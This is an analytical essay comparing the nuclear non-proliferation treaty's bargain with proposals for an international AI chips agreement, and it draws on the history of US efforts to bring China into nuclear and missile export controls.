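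The success was "secret" because of a selection effect. When a threat of sanctions works, the programme never starts and nobody imposes sanctions. The sanctions that observers do see fall on governments that expected them and went ahead anyway, so most visible cases are failures. Miller's thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, adds that recent seekers of the bomb have all been "rogue" states outside the American sphere of influence, as one would expect if the threat deterred the states inside it. The argument's weakness is that it relies on programmes that did not happen, and other things that could have discouraged them, such as growing membership of the treaty, changed in the same years.

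If Miller is right, the pressure worked because the United States had something to withdraw. South Korea and Taiwan depended on it for their security and had much to lose, while North Korea had almost nothing to lose. A supplier that has already cut a country off can no longer threaten to do so, though it can offer to resume supply. Miller (2019) also advises that when a target agrees to a bargain, sanctions relief should be prompt and meaningful, which again raises the problem of assurance.

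Coe and Vaynman, whose model of inspection appeared earlier, argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the superpowers used both threats and rewards to prevent proliferation. Both had learned from experience that a new nuclear state could disrupt an alliance, so they cooperated to prevent others from emerging. Enforcing the rules was practical only if most states complied willingly in exchange for benefits, leaving just a few to coerce. Coe and Vaynman document how the superpowers colluded in negotiating and enforcing the treaty, and they find support for their theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. They conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation.

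Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, also describes a mix of threats and bribes, but he starts from local rivalries. Two neighbours may both prefer that neither has the bomb, while each fears being the only one without it. For such states, the treaty's most valuable benefit could be the neighbour's promise to accept the same inspections, which doesn't require the superpowers to share any technology.

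Historians who treat the bargain as central point to how the treaty's terms changed during negotiation. The identical drafts that the superpowers presented in August 1967 had no article on disarmament and a weaker article on peaceful use than the final treaty. Mexico and other states without nuclear weapons pressed for stronger terms, and by mid-1968 they had obtained Article VI, on disarmament, and a duty to cooperate on civilian nuclear technology. On this view, such states would not have renounced the bomb indefinitely if the nuclear powers had kept theirs and offered nothing in return.

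The drafting history shows that governments wanted something in return, but not that they would have refused to sign without it, since even a government with no plans for a bomb had good reason to ask for a reactor. The bargain probably helped most by making an unequal treaty acceptable to the many states that were unlikely to build weapons. For the few that were seriously considering building them, alliances and threats seem to have mattered more than the bargain.

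### Does Article IV give a right to enrich uranium?

The centrifuges that enrich uranium to the 3–5% needed for most power stations can also enrich it to the roughly 90% used in weapons. Article IV does not mention enrichment, but Iran has long held that the article's "inalienable right" covers every stage of making nuclear fuel. American governments have replied that the treaty names no such right, and that a state which conceals nuclear work cannot claim the treaty's benefits. Miller notes that critics call the article a "giant loophole", because a state can use it to justify acquiring the means to make bomb material.

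The text supports Iran on one point. Article III's export condition covers equipment for the "production of special fissionable material", a term that includes enriched uranium, so the drafters expected members to trade in such equipment under safeguards. Japan and Germany enrich uranium without breaking the treaty. But Article IV ties the right to the ban on weapons, and it doesn't require anyone to sell a country an enrichment plant. The treaty also has no provision on whether a member that breaks its safeguards agreement keeps the right during the breach.

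Governments have dealt with the question through negotiation and force. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, and the Council then ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it did not. The 2015 nuclear deal left the legal argument unresolved. It let Iran enrich uranium up to 3.67%, in limited quantities and under closer inspection. It also suspended the UN sanctions, which returned in 2025.

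### The treaty in 2026

In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations for not cooperating with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites (Liechtenstein, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities the same month, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. It has since let inspectors into some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not into the bombed ones (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026.

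The conflict also helped prevent agreement at the treaty's review conference in New York that May. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the American delegation insisted on language criticising Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the final draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document.

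Even the draft was weak on disarmament. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear-weapon states worked together, despite their quarrels, to remove specific commitments from it. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists passages that were removed or weakened, including those on no first use of nuclear weapons and on halting production of material for them. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, warned the nuclear powers that if they neglected their own obligations, they should not assume other states would keep theirs. She also pointed out that the treaty's legal commitments remain in force. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, finds little reassurance in that, because a treaty also needs members who still accept its authority and invest in it.

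Diao and Shadati (2026) reported in a Chinese-language Xinhua article that Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called on the authorities in November to consider leaving the treaty. Tserkovny (2026) reported in the Russian magazine Profile that members of parliament had registered withdrawal bills by 23 November. Iran's case provides little evidence of what a member with a clean record can expect, since Iran's undeclared sites had been under investigation for years. But other governments have seen that admitting inspectors did not protect Iran's declared facilities from attack, and that a bombed state may then refuse to let inspectors back in.

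The great powers no longer enforce the treaty together as they once did. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. China, Russia and Niger voted against, and either China or Russia can veto new sanctions. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation the regime was built on. If Coe and Vaynman are right that the bargain needs great powers willing to enforce it jointly, this erosion endangers the treaty more than another failed conference would.

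## Could AI chips play the part that nuclear technology plays in that treaty?

The proposed Secure Chips Agreement would make the same exchange as the treaty, but with chips instead of reactors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes it in enough detail to test. Whether it could work depends on how similar chips are to nuclear material, and how similar China is to the countries that the nuclear powers offered their technology to.

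### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, pairs the agreement with a new International AI Agency. Like the IAEA, the agency would write standards, check whether members met them and help spread the technology's benefits. A country would meet the standards by regulating its own AI developers. The developers might have to notify their government before a very large training run, assess its risks, protect the finished model from theft and let independent testers examine it before release. Belfield would initially set the threshold for such a run at 10^26 arithmetic operations and expects it to rise.

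To give countries a reason to comply, the agreement's members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not meet the agency's standards. They could lift the ban if that state came into compliance. The export condition covers a country's whole AI industry, so it is stricter than the NPT's export rule and closer to the one the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted in 1992. Belfield's proposal also has no exempt class like the NPT's nuclear-weapon states, since the countries that make chips would have to meet the standards too.

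He expects the agreement to grow out of export controls in four phases:

1. Every advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a registry records its owners from the factory to its destruction. Six companies could supply enough reports to begin: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Suppliers document each transfer, so that the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip. Auditors visit a random sample of sites. They need not check every chip, because a frontier training run takes so many.
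3. New chips carry security features. These might confirm a chip's location, prevent users from linking too many chips together, require several parties to approve a large training run, or slow or disable a chip whose approval has lapsed.
4. Members withhold advanced chips from states that do not take part in the agency.

Only the fourth phase contains an exchange. The first three would suit any government that wanted to stop smuggling, and Belfield recommends them partly because they keep a later agreement possible. The Chinese government could see the sequence as years of tighter denial followed by an uncertain offer.

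Belfield accepts that China might see the agreement as hostile, but he thinks that view would not be entirely fair. When he wrote, the controls cut off all access to advanced chips, whereas the agreement would offer a path to looser restrictions if China could give verified assurances. The difference is smaller now that Washington reviews H200 sales case by case, but the Chinese state still can't get more chips by acting on AI safety.

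Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of the general hostility between the United States and China, China's objections to the export controls, and fears of Chinese espionage. States outside the agency cannot get the chips, so China could not use this path unless the agency admitted it or certified non-members. Belfield also leaves it to the participating states to reassess a country that has come into compliance. China would surely prefer inspectors to decide, since governments might withhold approval over Taiwan or trade.

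Belfield also concedes that restrictions encourage smuggling, algorithms that need less compute, and independent supply chains. He replies that the existing controls already create these incentives, that most assessments found smuggling relatively insignificant, and that self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. His point about smuggling is out of date, since smuggled chips now probably make up a large part of China's compute. His judgement on self-sufficiency has held up better, given how little Huawei produces compared with Nvidia.

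The other downside is that the agreement, like the NPT, could seem to divide the world unfairly into states that are allowed to have a powerful technology and states that are not. Belfield expects resentment from large chip buyers without strong AI regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

### How scarce are chips?

Belfield's best argument for the analogy is that fewer firms make AI chips than make nuclear equipment. He gives a range of 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use (civilian and military) item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Since these firms are in the United States or friendly countries, a few governments could run the agreement. They would also have few products to track, as Belfield puts the most advanced AI chips at under 1% of all high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000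 of all chips.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) disputes the comparison. It argues that an export cartel works only if its members control something others can't get without them, such as plutonium or enriched uranium. It says chips don't meet that condition because of smuggling, better algorithms and the likelihood that Chinese firms will eventually make equivalents.

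Nuclear technology was harder to control than this suggests. The non-proliferation regime survived the spread of centrifuges, which shows that such a regime can outlast the scarcity it began with if states have other reasons to hold back by then, such as an alliance with the United States or a norm against nuclear weapons. But China has no American alliance to lose, and there is no comparable norm against building powerful AI.

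So a chips agreement would have limited time to become worth keeping for other reasons. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite estimates that the West's control of key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and they think strict enforcement could extend it to ten. Belfield notes that the IAEA, by comparison, took thirteen years from its founding to agree on its model for inspections.

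### What happens when chips go out of date?

Belfield considers it crucial that states can't easily stockpile advanced chips. New generations arrive so quickly that a company has to keep buying to stay competitive. A supplier therefore keeps its leverage after the first delivery, much as a supplier of reactor fuel does. The comparison is imperfect because a data centre that gets no new chips still runs as fast as before, at least until the equipment wears out, whereas a power station stops without fuel.

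Rapid obsolescence makes a cut-off powerful if the supplier wants to keep China from catching up, because American labs would move on to better chips. It is much less helpful for keeping everyone below some dangerous level of capability. That level does not rise when Nvidia releases a new chip, and better algorithms may let a developer reach it with the chips it already has.

The commentary in AI Frontiers argues that even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the benefits of AI increase gradually with performance. It counts this against the analogy, but the difference is useful in bargaining. A supplier can increase chip deliveries a little after a year of good conduct and reduce them after a minor violation, whereas no one could supply a fraction of a nuclear weapon. However, everyone recognises a nuclear test as a breach, and a gradual technology may provide no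 similar event.

Obsolescence would also make the promise of access harder to write down. Negotiators would have to redefine an advanced chip every year or two, whereas they never had to redefine a nuclear weapon after 1968. If the agreement guaranteed China a specific chip model, that guarantee would soon be worth little. If it guaranteed chips no more than a set amount behind the best, the United States would be committing to sell products that nobody had designed yet.

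### Can anyone tell a permitted use from a forbidden one?

In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, so they asked what kind of overlap prevents arms control. They considered two dimensions. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity. When it is low, inspectors must see more. The second is integration, or how widely the technology is used in the armed forces and the economy. When it is high, anything inspectors see may reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement.

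Military uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, but the technology is not widely integrated into the rest of a country's military and economy. Inspectors need close access to an enrichment plant to know what it is for, but that access reveals little about the country's tanks or its car industry. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors as industrial spies. They did not mention military risks beyond the civilian nuclear programme, and they saw that inspection could reassure Moscow.

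Vaynman and Volpe place a technology in a "dead zone" when its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones and it is widely integrated. They put cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites there, and found almost no arms control agreements on technologies in this zone. The one exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, and suggest that governments might do better to regulate harmful behaviour than to limit the technology. They admit that governments could then respond only after the damage is done.

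Their study excluded components such as microprocessors, so its evidence does not directly cover chips. This is a weak defence of a chips agreement, though, because they expected most of the excluded technologies to look like dead-zone cases and knew of no agreements limiting them.

A better reply is to change what the agreement forbids. If it limited the size of training runs, whoever carried them out, inspectors would not need to work out whom each data centre was serving, as they would under a ban on military AI. Belfield's compute threshold works this way, using size as a stand-in for danger because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

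Inspectors would still have to distinguish training a new model from running existing ones, which can use the same chips. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, call compute the nearest thing AI has to uranium, but they point out that computations leave no physical trace. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but they can't tell from looking at a chip what it calculated last month. They can also schedule visits based on how long a country would need to make enough material for one bomb, but they have no reliable way to estimate how long it would need to make a dangerous AI model.

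Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose building the check into the hardware. A secure processor beside each chip would monitor the chip's instructions and block any that broke an agreed rule, such as a limit on the size of a training run. The chip would disable itself if someone tampered with it. They consider the design technically feasible, but millions of chips already in use lack it, and an agreement could not rely on it for those.

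The history of rockets gives this approach some support. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, partly because the same boosters and launch sites served their space programmes. By the early 1970s missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change, more than better satellites, removed the need for inspections and made the first limits on missiles possible. How easily a technology's military and civilian uses can be told apart can therefore change. But missiles and space rockets diverged because they had different jobs, whereas customers want AI chips that can do everything.

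### Can anyone count and cap AI?

Dodge and Hochberg reject the project altogether. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, while AI is a general capability that depends on a country's whole industrial base. One model can draft a legal brief in the morning, write a fraudulent email at noon and help design a protein in the evening, and nothing in an inventory changes. They think that computing time, trained models and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped. They also expect China to break any agreement while American companies obey it. (The authors disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing the argument about counting.)

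The argument is convincing about models, because a trained model is a file and a state could hide a copy. It is less convincing about chips, because the paper's alternative depends on controlling them. Under that alternative, the United States would deny China and several other countries advanced hardware, including chips already in circulation and remote access to chips elsewhere. Enforcing this would require knowing a great deal about where chips were, and a government could use the same knowledge to count deliveries to a member of an agreement. If smuggling makes that count unreliable, it also weakens denial.

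Their warning about cheating is harder to answer. Conditional supply offers some protection, because a supplier that discovers a violation can stop the next shipment without persuading anyone to disarm. But it must first discover the violation, and Chinese-made or smuggled chips would not appear in the suppliers' records. Those records would give only a minimum, and a total count would require China to declare its own production.

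Dodge and Hochberg also cite Atoms for Peace, under which some of the shared technology and trained people ended up in weapons programmes. The precedent is less clear than they suggest, because Fuhrmann and Miller disagree over whether civilian help encouraged such programmes. A buyer of AI chips, however, would gain some of the capability that the supplier feared even without diverting them, by using them as declared to train better commercial models.

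### What is the civilian use worth?

Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, according to AI Frontiers, while AI can be useful in almost any industry. Chips should therefore be a stronger incentive than reactors were, so the weak evidence that reactors persuaded states to join the NPT does not show that chips would fail to persuade states to join a compute agreement.

The United States has more reason to hesitate over selling AI chips to China than the nuclear powers had over sharing nuclear technology. The nuclear powers could usually help other countries generate electricity without adding to their military power, as long as the safeguards worked. A power station in Mexico, for example, did not weaken the United States. But a large new data centre in China might help China's exporters, armed forces and AI researchers, and the more China would gain from the chips,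 the more Washington would worry about selling them.

Suppliers might partly separate the two uses. Belfield suggests that states that could not buy normal chips might receive versions with limits on how many can work together. These would be poor for frontier training but could run smaller models for businesses and hospitals. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse mention the possibility of giving states that do not develop frontier models subsidised use of other countries' models. Either offer might attract a country with no frontier labs, but China has several and would be giving up more than it received.

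### Is China a recipient or a co-author?

The NPT's promise of civilian nuclear technology was meant for states without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union did not need it. In August 1967, President Johnson announced that the two superpowers were submitting a draft treaty as co-chairmen of the negotiations in Geneva (*Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, 1967). Mexico's delegate congratulated them as the "main co-authors of the joint draft", according to a record of the negotiations in the National Security Archive.

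The Soviet Union helped decide what other states would receive under the treaty and who could change its rules. During the drafting, the United States accepted a Soviet text for Article IV, which covers access, that included the phrases "inalienable right" and "without discrimination", according to a summary in the NonPro Archive (2023). The United States also agreed that the nuclear powers could veto amendments.

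The Soviet Union's reasons for cooperating had little to do with American technology. In a discussion published by ISSF, an academic forum on international security, the historian Leopoldo Nuti stresses Soviet concern about West Germany and nuclear weapons, and also points to the strategic parity the Soviet Union was gradually reaching with the United States. War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* describes American and Soviet officials who shared sensitive intelligence and saw each other as genuine partners on non-proliferation. They backed each other so often that other governments complained of "superpower collusion".

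China looks like a recipient in chips, where it depends on foreign supply, but more like a co-author in AI models, where only the United States is ahead of it. Its diplomacy also suggests that it wants to help write the rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg see as an attempt to build an institution in which Beijing sets the terms. Even if one doesn't share their suspicion, a government that proposes its own organisation seems unlikely to accept a certificate from someone else's.

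If China is a recipient, chips are the main inducement, and the bargain depends on the value of access (g in the earlier illustration) and the chance that access lasts (q). The precedents are discouraging. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) observe in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that IAEA-style monitoring has applied largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted such intrusive monitoring. They still regard non-proliferation, combined with norms about use, as the only multilateral approach with a strong precedent for powerful technologies with military uses. But that precedent concerns restraint by weaker states. They find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

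A laggard might nevertheless have good reasons to accept. *The IAEA Solution* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, models a race in which new technologies can harm both sides. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When winning is very valuable, the bargain is possible only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. If the gap is too small, the laggard prefers to try to win, and if it is too large, the leader doesn't fear a race enough to share discoveries to avoid one. The United States and China may have both problems, since the gap in models is small enough for Beijing to hope it can win and the gap in chips is large enough for Washington to be confident.

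In the model, it also matters whether the leader compensates the laggard with money or with knowledge. A leader that pays money may stop once the laggard has fallen too far behind to threaten it, and a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its promise. Ordinary chips would work somewhat like shared knowledge, because China would keep those it had received. Chips that stop working when Washington withholds approval would not, since they would protect the United States against Chinese cheating but leave China exposed if the United States broke its promise. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse would require several authorised parties to approve any change to the rules in the chips, which could give China a share of the control.

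If China helps write the agreement, g matters less than r, the value of American restraint. The two countries might agree because both fear that a terrorist group or a third state could get a dangerous model, or because each fears what the other might build. Chips would then mainly be a way to enforce the rules on others. A purchase guarantee could still help show that the United States did not intend to use the agreement to hold China back.

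However, the United States and the Soviet Union, which drafted the NPT together, left themselves largely free of the duties they wrote for others. If the United States and China did the same, the agreement would exempt the two countries that train the most powerful models. They would also need limits on each other, and the treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles are better precedents for those. Belfield mentions an arrangement modelled on the START treaties as a possible further institution but does not develop the idea.

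The introduction to *The Nuclear Club*, a history of the NPT, describes China as one of five "legacy members" whose status as nuclear powers the treaty recognised. An AI agreement could also recognise China as a frontier AI power, which might matter to Beijing as much as a shipment of chips. Washington would have to accept that status as permanent, and most arguments for denying China chips depend on the premise that it should not.

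China could also become a chip exporter during the life of an agreement. If Huawei eventually makes enough good chips to export, a state that fails the agency's checks could buy from China instead. The members would then need China to apply the same export rules, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group needed France to in the 1970s. But China would be harder to tempt with American chips once it had its own to export, and it would expect a say in the rules it was asked to enforce.

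## What happened when China itself was outside export-control regimes?

From the early 1980s, the United States tried to bring China into controls on dangerous technology by withholding other technology from it. At the time, China opposed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had almost no rules on what its nuclear companies could export. By 2004 it had joined both the treaty and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but it never got into the equivalent group for missiles, the Missile Technology Control Regime. In both fields, American negotiators wanted China to stop supplying other countries and could offer it reactors or satellite business in return.

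The fullest account comes from the political scientist Evan Medeiros, who later advised President Obama on Asia. In *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (2002), he credits American pressure and incentives with much of the change in China's conduct. His later book, *Reluctant Restraint*, takes the same view, according to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary. His evidence about Chinese motives comes largely from interviews with officials he could not name.

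### Reactors in return for nuclear restraint

In 1963 the Chinese government declared that the more socialist countries had nuclear weapons, the safer world peace would be. Five years later it denounced the NPT as a superpower plot. In the early 1980s Chinese companies sold uranium or heavy water without safeguards to Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and even China's rival India. Pakistan got much more, including, according to American intelligence, a basic bomb design and some highly enriched uranium.

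China wanted American reactors because energy shortages were holding back its economy. American law barred companies from selling them until the two governments had a nuclear cooperation agreement. Talks began in 1981, but Washington halted them the next year over China's nuclear exports. After they resumed, China joined the IAEA in January 1984 and promised to put safeguards on everything nuclear it sold. That month Premier Zhao Ziyang said in a White House toast that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons.

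Reports then emerged that Chinese scientists had visited Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. An American envoy gave Beijing a written summary of what he thought it had promised. Chinese officials refused to sign it, though he said they accepted it orally. The two governments still signed the cooperation agreement in July 1985. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, Congress allowed the agreement but required the president to certify China's conduct before any exports began. President Reagan was unwilling to do so. Congress added another condition after the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989.

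China waited more than twelve years for the agreement it had signed to take effect. The delay was partly due to China's continued help for Pakistan's weapons programme, not just American bad faith. But it made the American offer less valuable, because China bought reactors from France, Canada and Russia in the meantime.

During the 1990s Washington obtained smaller concessions by threatening other things China valued. In 1992 China cancelled the sale of a research reactor to Iran just before a close vote in Congress on its normal trade status. In 1996 American officials learned that a Chinese company had sold the Kahuta laboratory 5,000 ring magnets for centrifuges. The United States approved no export loans for projects in China for three months. Beijing then promised not to assist any nuclear plant that lacked safeguards, and Washington decided against sanctions.

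The State Department next used the dormant 1985 agreement as an incentive, setting four conditions for bringing it into force. China had to end all help for Pakistan's unsafeguarded plants and weapons programme, adopt effective export controls, join an international export-control group, and curtail nuclear cooperation with Iran. China met all four in 1997. It published regulations with a control list identical to that of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and joined the Zangger Committee, a smaller body of nuclear exporters. At a summit in October, President Jiang Zemin's government agreed to cancel two power reactors and a uranium conversion plant for Iran, and to start no new nuclear projects there. The NPT did not require China to limit this cooperation, since Iran was then a member in good standing.

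In *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the China-United States Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, Clinton (1998) certified that China had given "clear and unequivocal assurances" about its exports. According to the letter, China had also agreed that the United States could demand an inventory of everything it supplied and visit sites in China to confirm how the items were being used, for as long as they stayed in the country. Congress finished its review in March 1998, and the agreement took effect.

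Both sides then mostly kept their word. The Congressional Research Service found that public American intelligence reports covering 1997 to 2011 show no Chinese nuclear cooperation with Iran. China kept the promise even in 1999, when it froze arms control talks after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade. The United States allowed Westinghouse to sell China four advanced reactors in 2007 and to transfer the technology for building more. The two governments renewed the agreement in 2015, but in 2018 the Trump administration restricted new transfers of nuclear technology, citing the risk of military use.

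Pakistan remained the exception. When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, the other members agreed that it could finish the reactors it had begun there. China later agreed to build three more, all under safeguards. American officials called these deals inconsistent with the group's rules, but the United States had also put a partner ahead of the rules with the 2008 exemption for India.

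### Satellite launches in return for missile restraint

Since 1987, supplier states in the voluntary Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) have restricted exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and of the technology to make them. China took no part in negotiating the regime. In 1988 news broke that China had sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a much longer range, in a deal worth about $3 billion.

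Washington's main inducement was permission to launch American-made satellites on Chinese rockets, which earned Chinese companies $15–30 million a launch. The same bargain recurred for more than a decade:

| Date | What Washington did | What China promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Offered to license satellite launches | Restraint in selling medium-range missiles, which it did not define | Chinese companies offered two new missiles, the M-9 and M-11, to several countries |
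| December 1989 | Exempted three satellites from its Tiananmen sanctions | No more medium-range missiles for the Middle East | A training version of the M-11 went to Pakistan |
| 1991–92 | Sanctioned two Chinese companies and blocked satellites and fast computers, then relented | To follow the MTCR's guidelines | China cancelled the sale of M-9s to Syria, but the two sides disagreed about the M-11 |
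| 1993–94 | Imposed sanctions over M-11 technology for Pakistan, then lifted them | To export no missile inherently capable of exceeding the MTCR's limits | Chinese companies went on selling parts and know-how |
| 2000–01 | Waived sanctions for past exports and offered to resume satellite licences | To stop helping other countries build nuclear-capable missiles, and to publish export controls | Washington imposed new sanctions in 2001, and China published the controls in 2002 |

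The M-11 missile dispute shows how a written promise can fail. China advertised the missile as carrying 800 kilograms for 290 kilometres, just inside the range limit. It could fly farther with a lighter warhead, so American officials considered it forbidden. Secretary of State James Baker told Congress that China's 1991 promise covered the M-11, but years later he conceded it probably did not. The 1994 wording closed the gap by basing the limit on what a missile could do, regardless of the warhead its maker advertised. Negotiators could have a similar dispute over chips like the H20.

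China also had reason to doubt American promises. In 1982 the United States had promised to limit and gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. In September 1992 President Bush, trailing in the polls, went to the Texas factory that made F-16 fighters and announced the sale of 150 of them to Taiwan. For most of that year, according to Medeiros, China had seemed to be keeping its missile promise. After the announcement, Chinese officials argued that they would respect American security concerns when the United States respected theirs. The trade with Pakistan had begun before the F-16 sale, so we can't tell how much of the later trade was retaliation.

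The United States kept its side of the bargain only intermittently. China launched American satellites during the 1990s, but Washington suspended licences over both Tiananmen and missiles. In 1999, amid fears that American companies had helped Chinese engineers improve their rockets, Congress put satellites under military export controls, and the launches soon ended. Restraint on missiles could not protect China from penalties imposed for other reasons, as Pauly would expect when a coercer has several demands.

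In 2004 China applied to join the MTCR, whose members decide by consensus. They did not admit it because the United States objected that Chinese companies were still selling missile technology. Kan (2012) gave evidence for this in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, which still listed Pakistan among the reported recipients of Chinese technology. Even so, China's conduct had improved. By then a senior State Department official had said that China no longer sold complete missiles of the kind the MTCR restricts, and that its government was not behind the remaining trade.

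### Exclusion without an offer

In April 2011 Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China unless a law specifically authorised it. Congress has since renewed the restriction, with some exceptions. Its sponsor, Representative Frank Wolf, cited espionage and human rights, but the law listed no steps China could take to end the restriction. China made no concessions, and the United States had not promised anything in return for them.

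China launched the first module of a permanent space station in April 2021 and finished assembling the basic structure in late 2022. Its leaders had made a station the final stage of their crewed space programme in 1992 and approved its construction in 2010, both before Congress acted. The idea therefore did not come from China's exclusion, though the restriction may have strengthened the leaders' resolve.

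The station is also a poor guide to how quickly China could replace foreign chips, because a government can build one station at almost any cost, whereas AI developers need millions of chips at a price they can afford. The case is more useful on the timing of an offer. A place on an American-led station would have been worth a lot to China in 2005 and is worth much less now that it has its own. An offer of chips could similarly lose its value as China learns to make its own.

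### Why did China change?

The same American administrations pressed the same Chinese leaders over nuclear and missile exports, often with similar threats, but made much more progress on nuclear exports, so American pressure alone can't explain the difference. Medeiros also considers whether Chinese officials accepted the purpose of the controls, whether their ministries could enforce a promise, and China's other foreign policy goals.

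China's security interests explain part of the difference. It already had the bomb and feared that Japan or Taiwan might build one, so it gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Chinese officials saw no comparable gain in limiting missiles, which they regarded as ordinary weapons. They asked why the United States could sell strike aircraft, which they thought more effective, while objecting to China's missile sales. China's aerospace industry also badly needed customers after the government cut its orders, and its engineers developed the M-9 missile solely for export.

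Status probably mattered most in China's decision to join the NPT. Chinese officials had been debating membership since about 1987, as the superpowers began to cut their arsenals and more developing countries joined. After Tiananmen, China's leaders wanted to end their diplomatic isolation. When France announced in June 1991 that it would join, China faced being the only declared nuclear power outside the treaty. In August it announced that it would join too, during a visit by the prime minister of Japan, China's largest aid donor, and it acceded in 1992. Chinese nuclear officials also hoped membership would let China buy American reactors, but this was one reason among several.

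Domestic learning is harder to separate from American pressure. In the 1980s the nuclear ministry decided on its own exports without consulting the Foreign Ministry, which had few experts on the subject. Foreign Ministry officials privately admitted that they had not known about the ring magnet sale. The embarrassment helped persuade Beijing to write stricter rules, but Beijing might not have been embarrassed if Washington had not turned the sale into a crisis.

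The best evidence for American influence is the 1997 promise on Iran. It went beyond China's treaty duties and damaged relations with an important oil supplier, and some in the Chinese military and defence industry opposed it. Yet China does not seem to have made the promise in order to get reactors. It had scaled back its nuclear power plans, and it bought no American reactors in the first years of the agreement. Chinese officials told Medeiros that Jiang wanted a successful summit and better relations with the United States. The reactors mattered mainly as a sign that the relationship was improving. Chips are worth far more to China than American reactors were in 1997, but this history suggests that offering them would achieve less amid new sanctions.

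### How far the precedent applies to AI

The biggest difference from a compute agreement is that the United States was asking China to limit what it sold to others. China could stop helping Iran and Pakistan without giving up any of its own warheads. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it also chose which of its plants the IAEA could inspect. A limit on large training runs would restrict China's own most advanced AI developers, and China conceded nothing comparable on reactors or missiles.

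The treaty banning nuclear tests came closest to limiting China's own weapons. China stopped testing in 1996, after completing a last series of tests, and signed the treaty that year. The ban applied equally to the United States, and neither country has ratified it. This suggests that China might accept a limit on its own programme if the limit is mutual and comes after it has done the work it considers essential. Today that might mean waiting until Chinese AI developers had caught up. Washington would then have less to offer China in exchange for a limit, and more reason to fear Chinese AI.

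The site visits that China accepted under the nuclear agreement are a more encouraging precedent, because they show that China can let a rival check how it uses imported technology on its own soil. But the checks covered only what the United States had supplied. Similar visits could confirm where American chips were and perhaps how China was using them, but they would leave Huawei's chips uninspected.

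Violations of a compute agreement would also be harder to detect than weapons-related exports. American satellites spotted a reactor that China was building in Algeria, and intelligence agencies learned of the ring magnets. But in 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it until inspectors searched the cargo and found none. The United States never apologised, and many Chinese people came to see non-proliferation policy as a way to hold their country back. A forbidden training run would leave less evidence than a shipload of chemicals, so false accusations could be more common.

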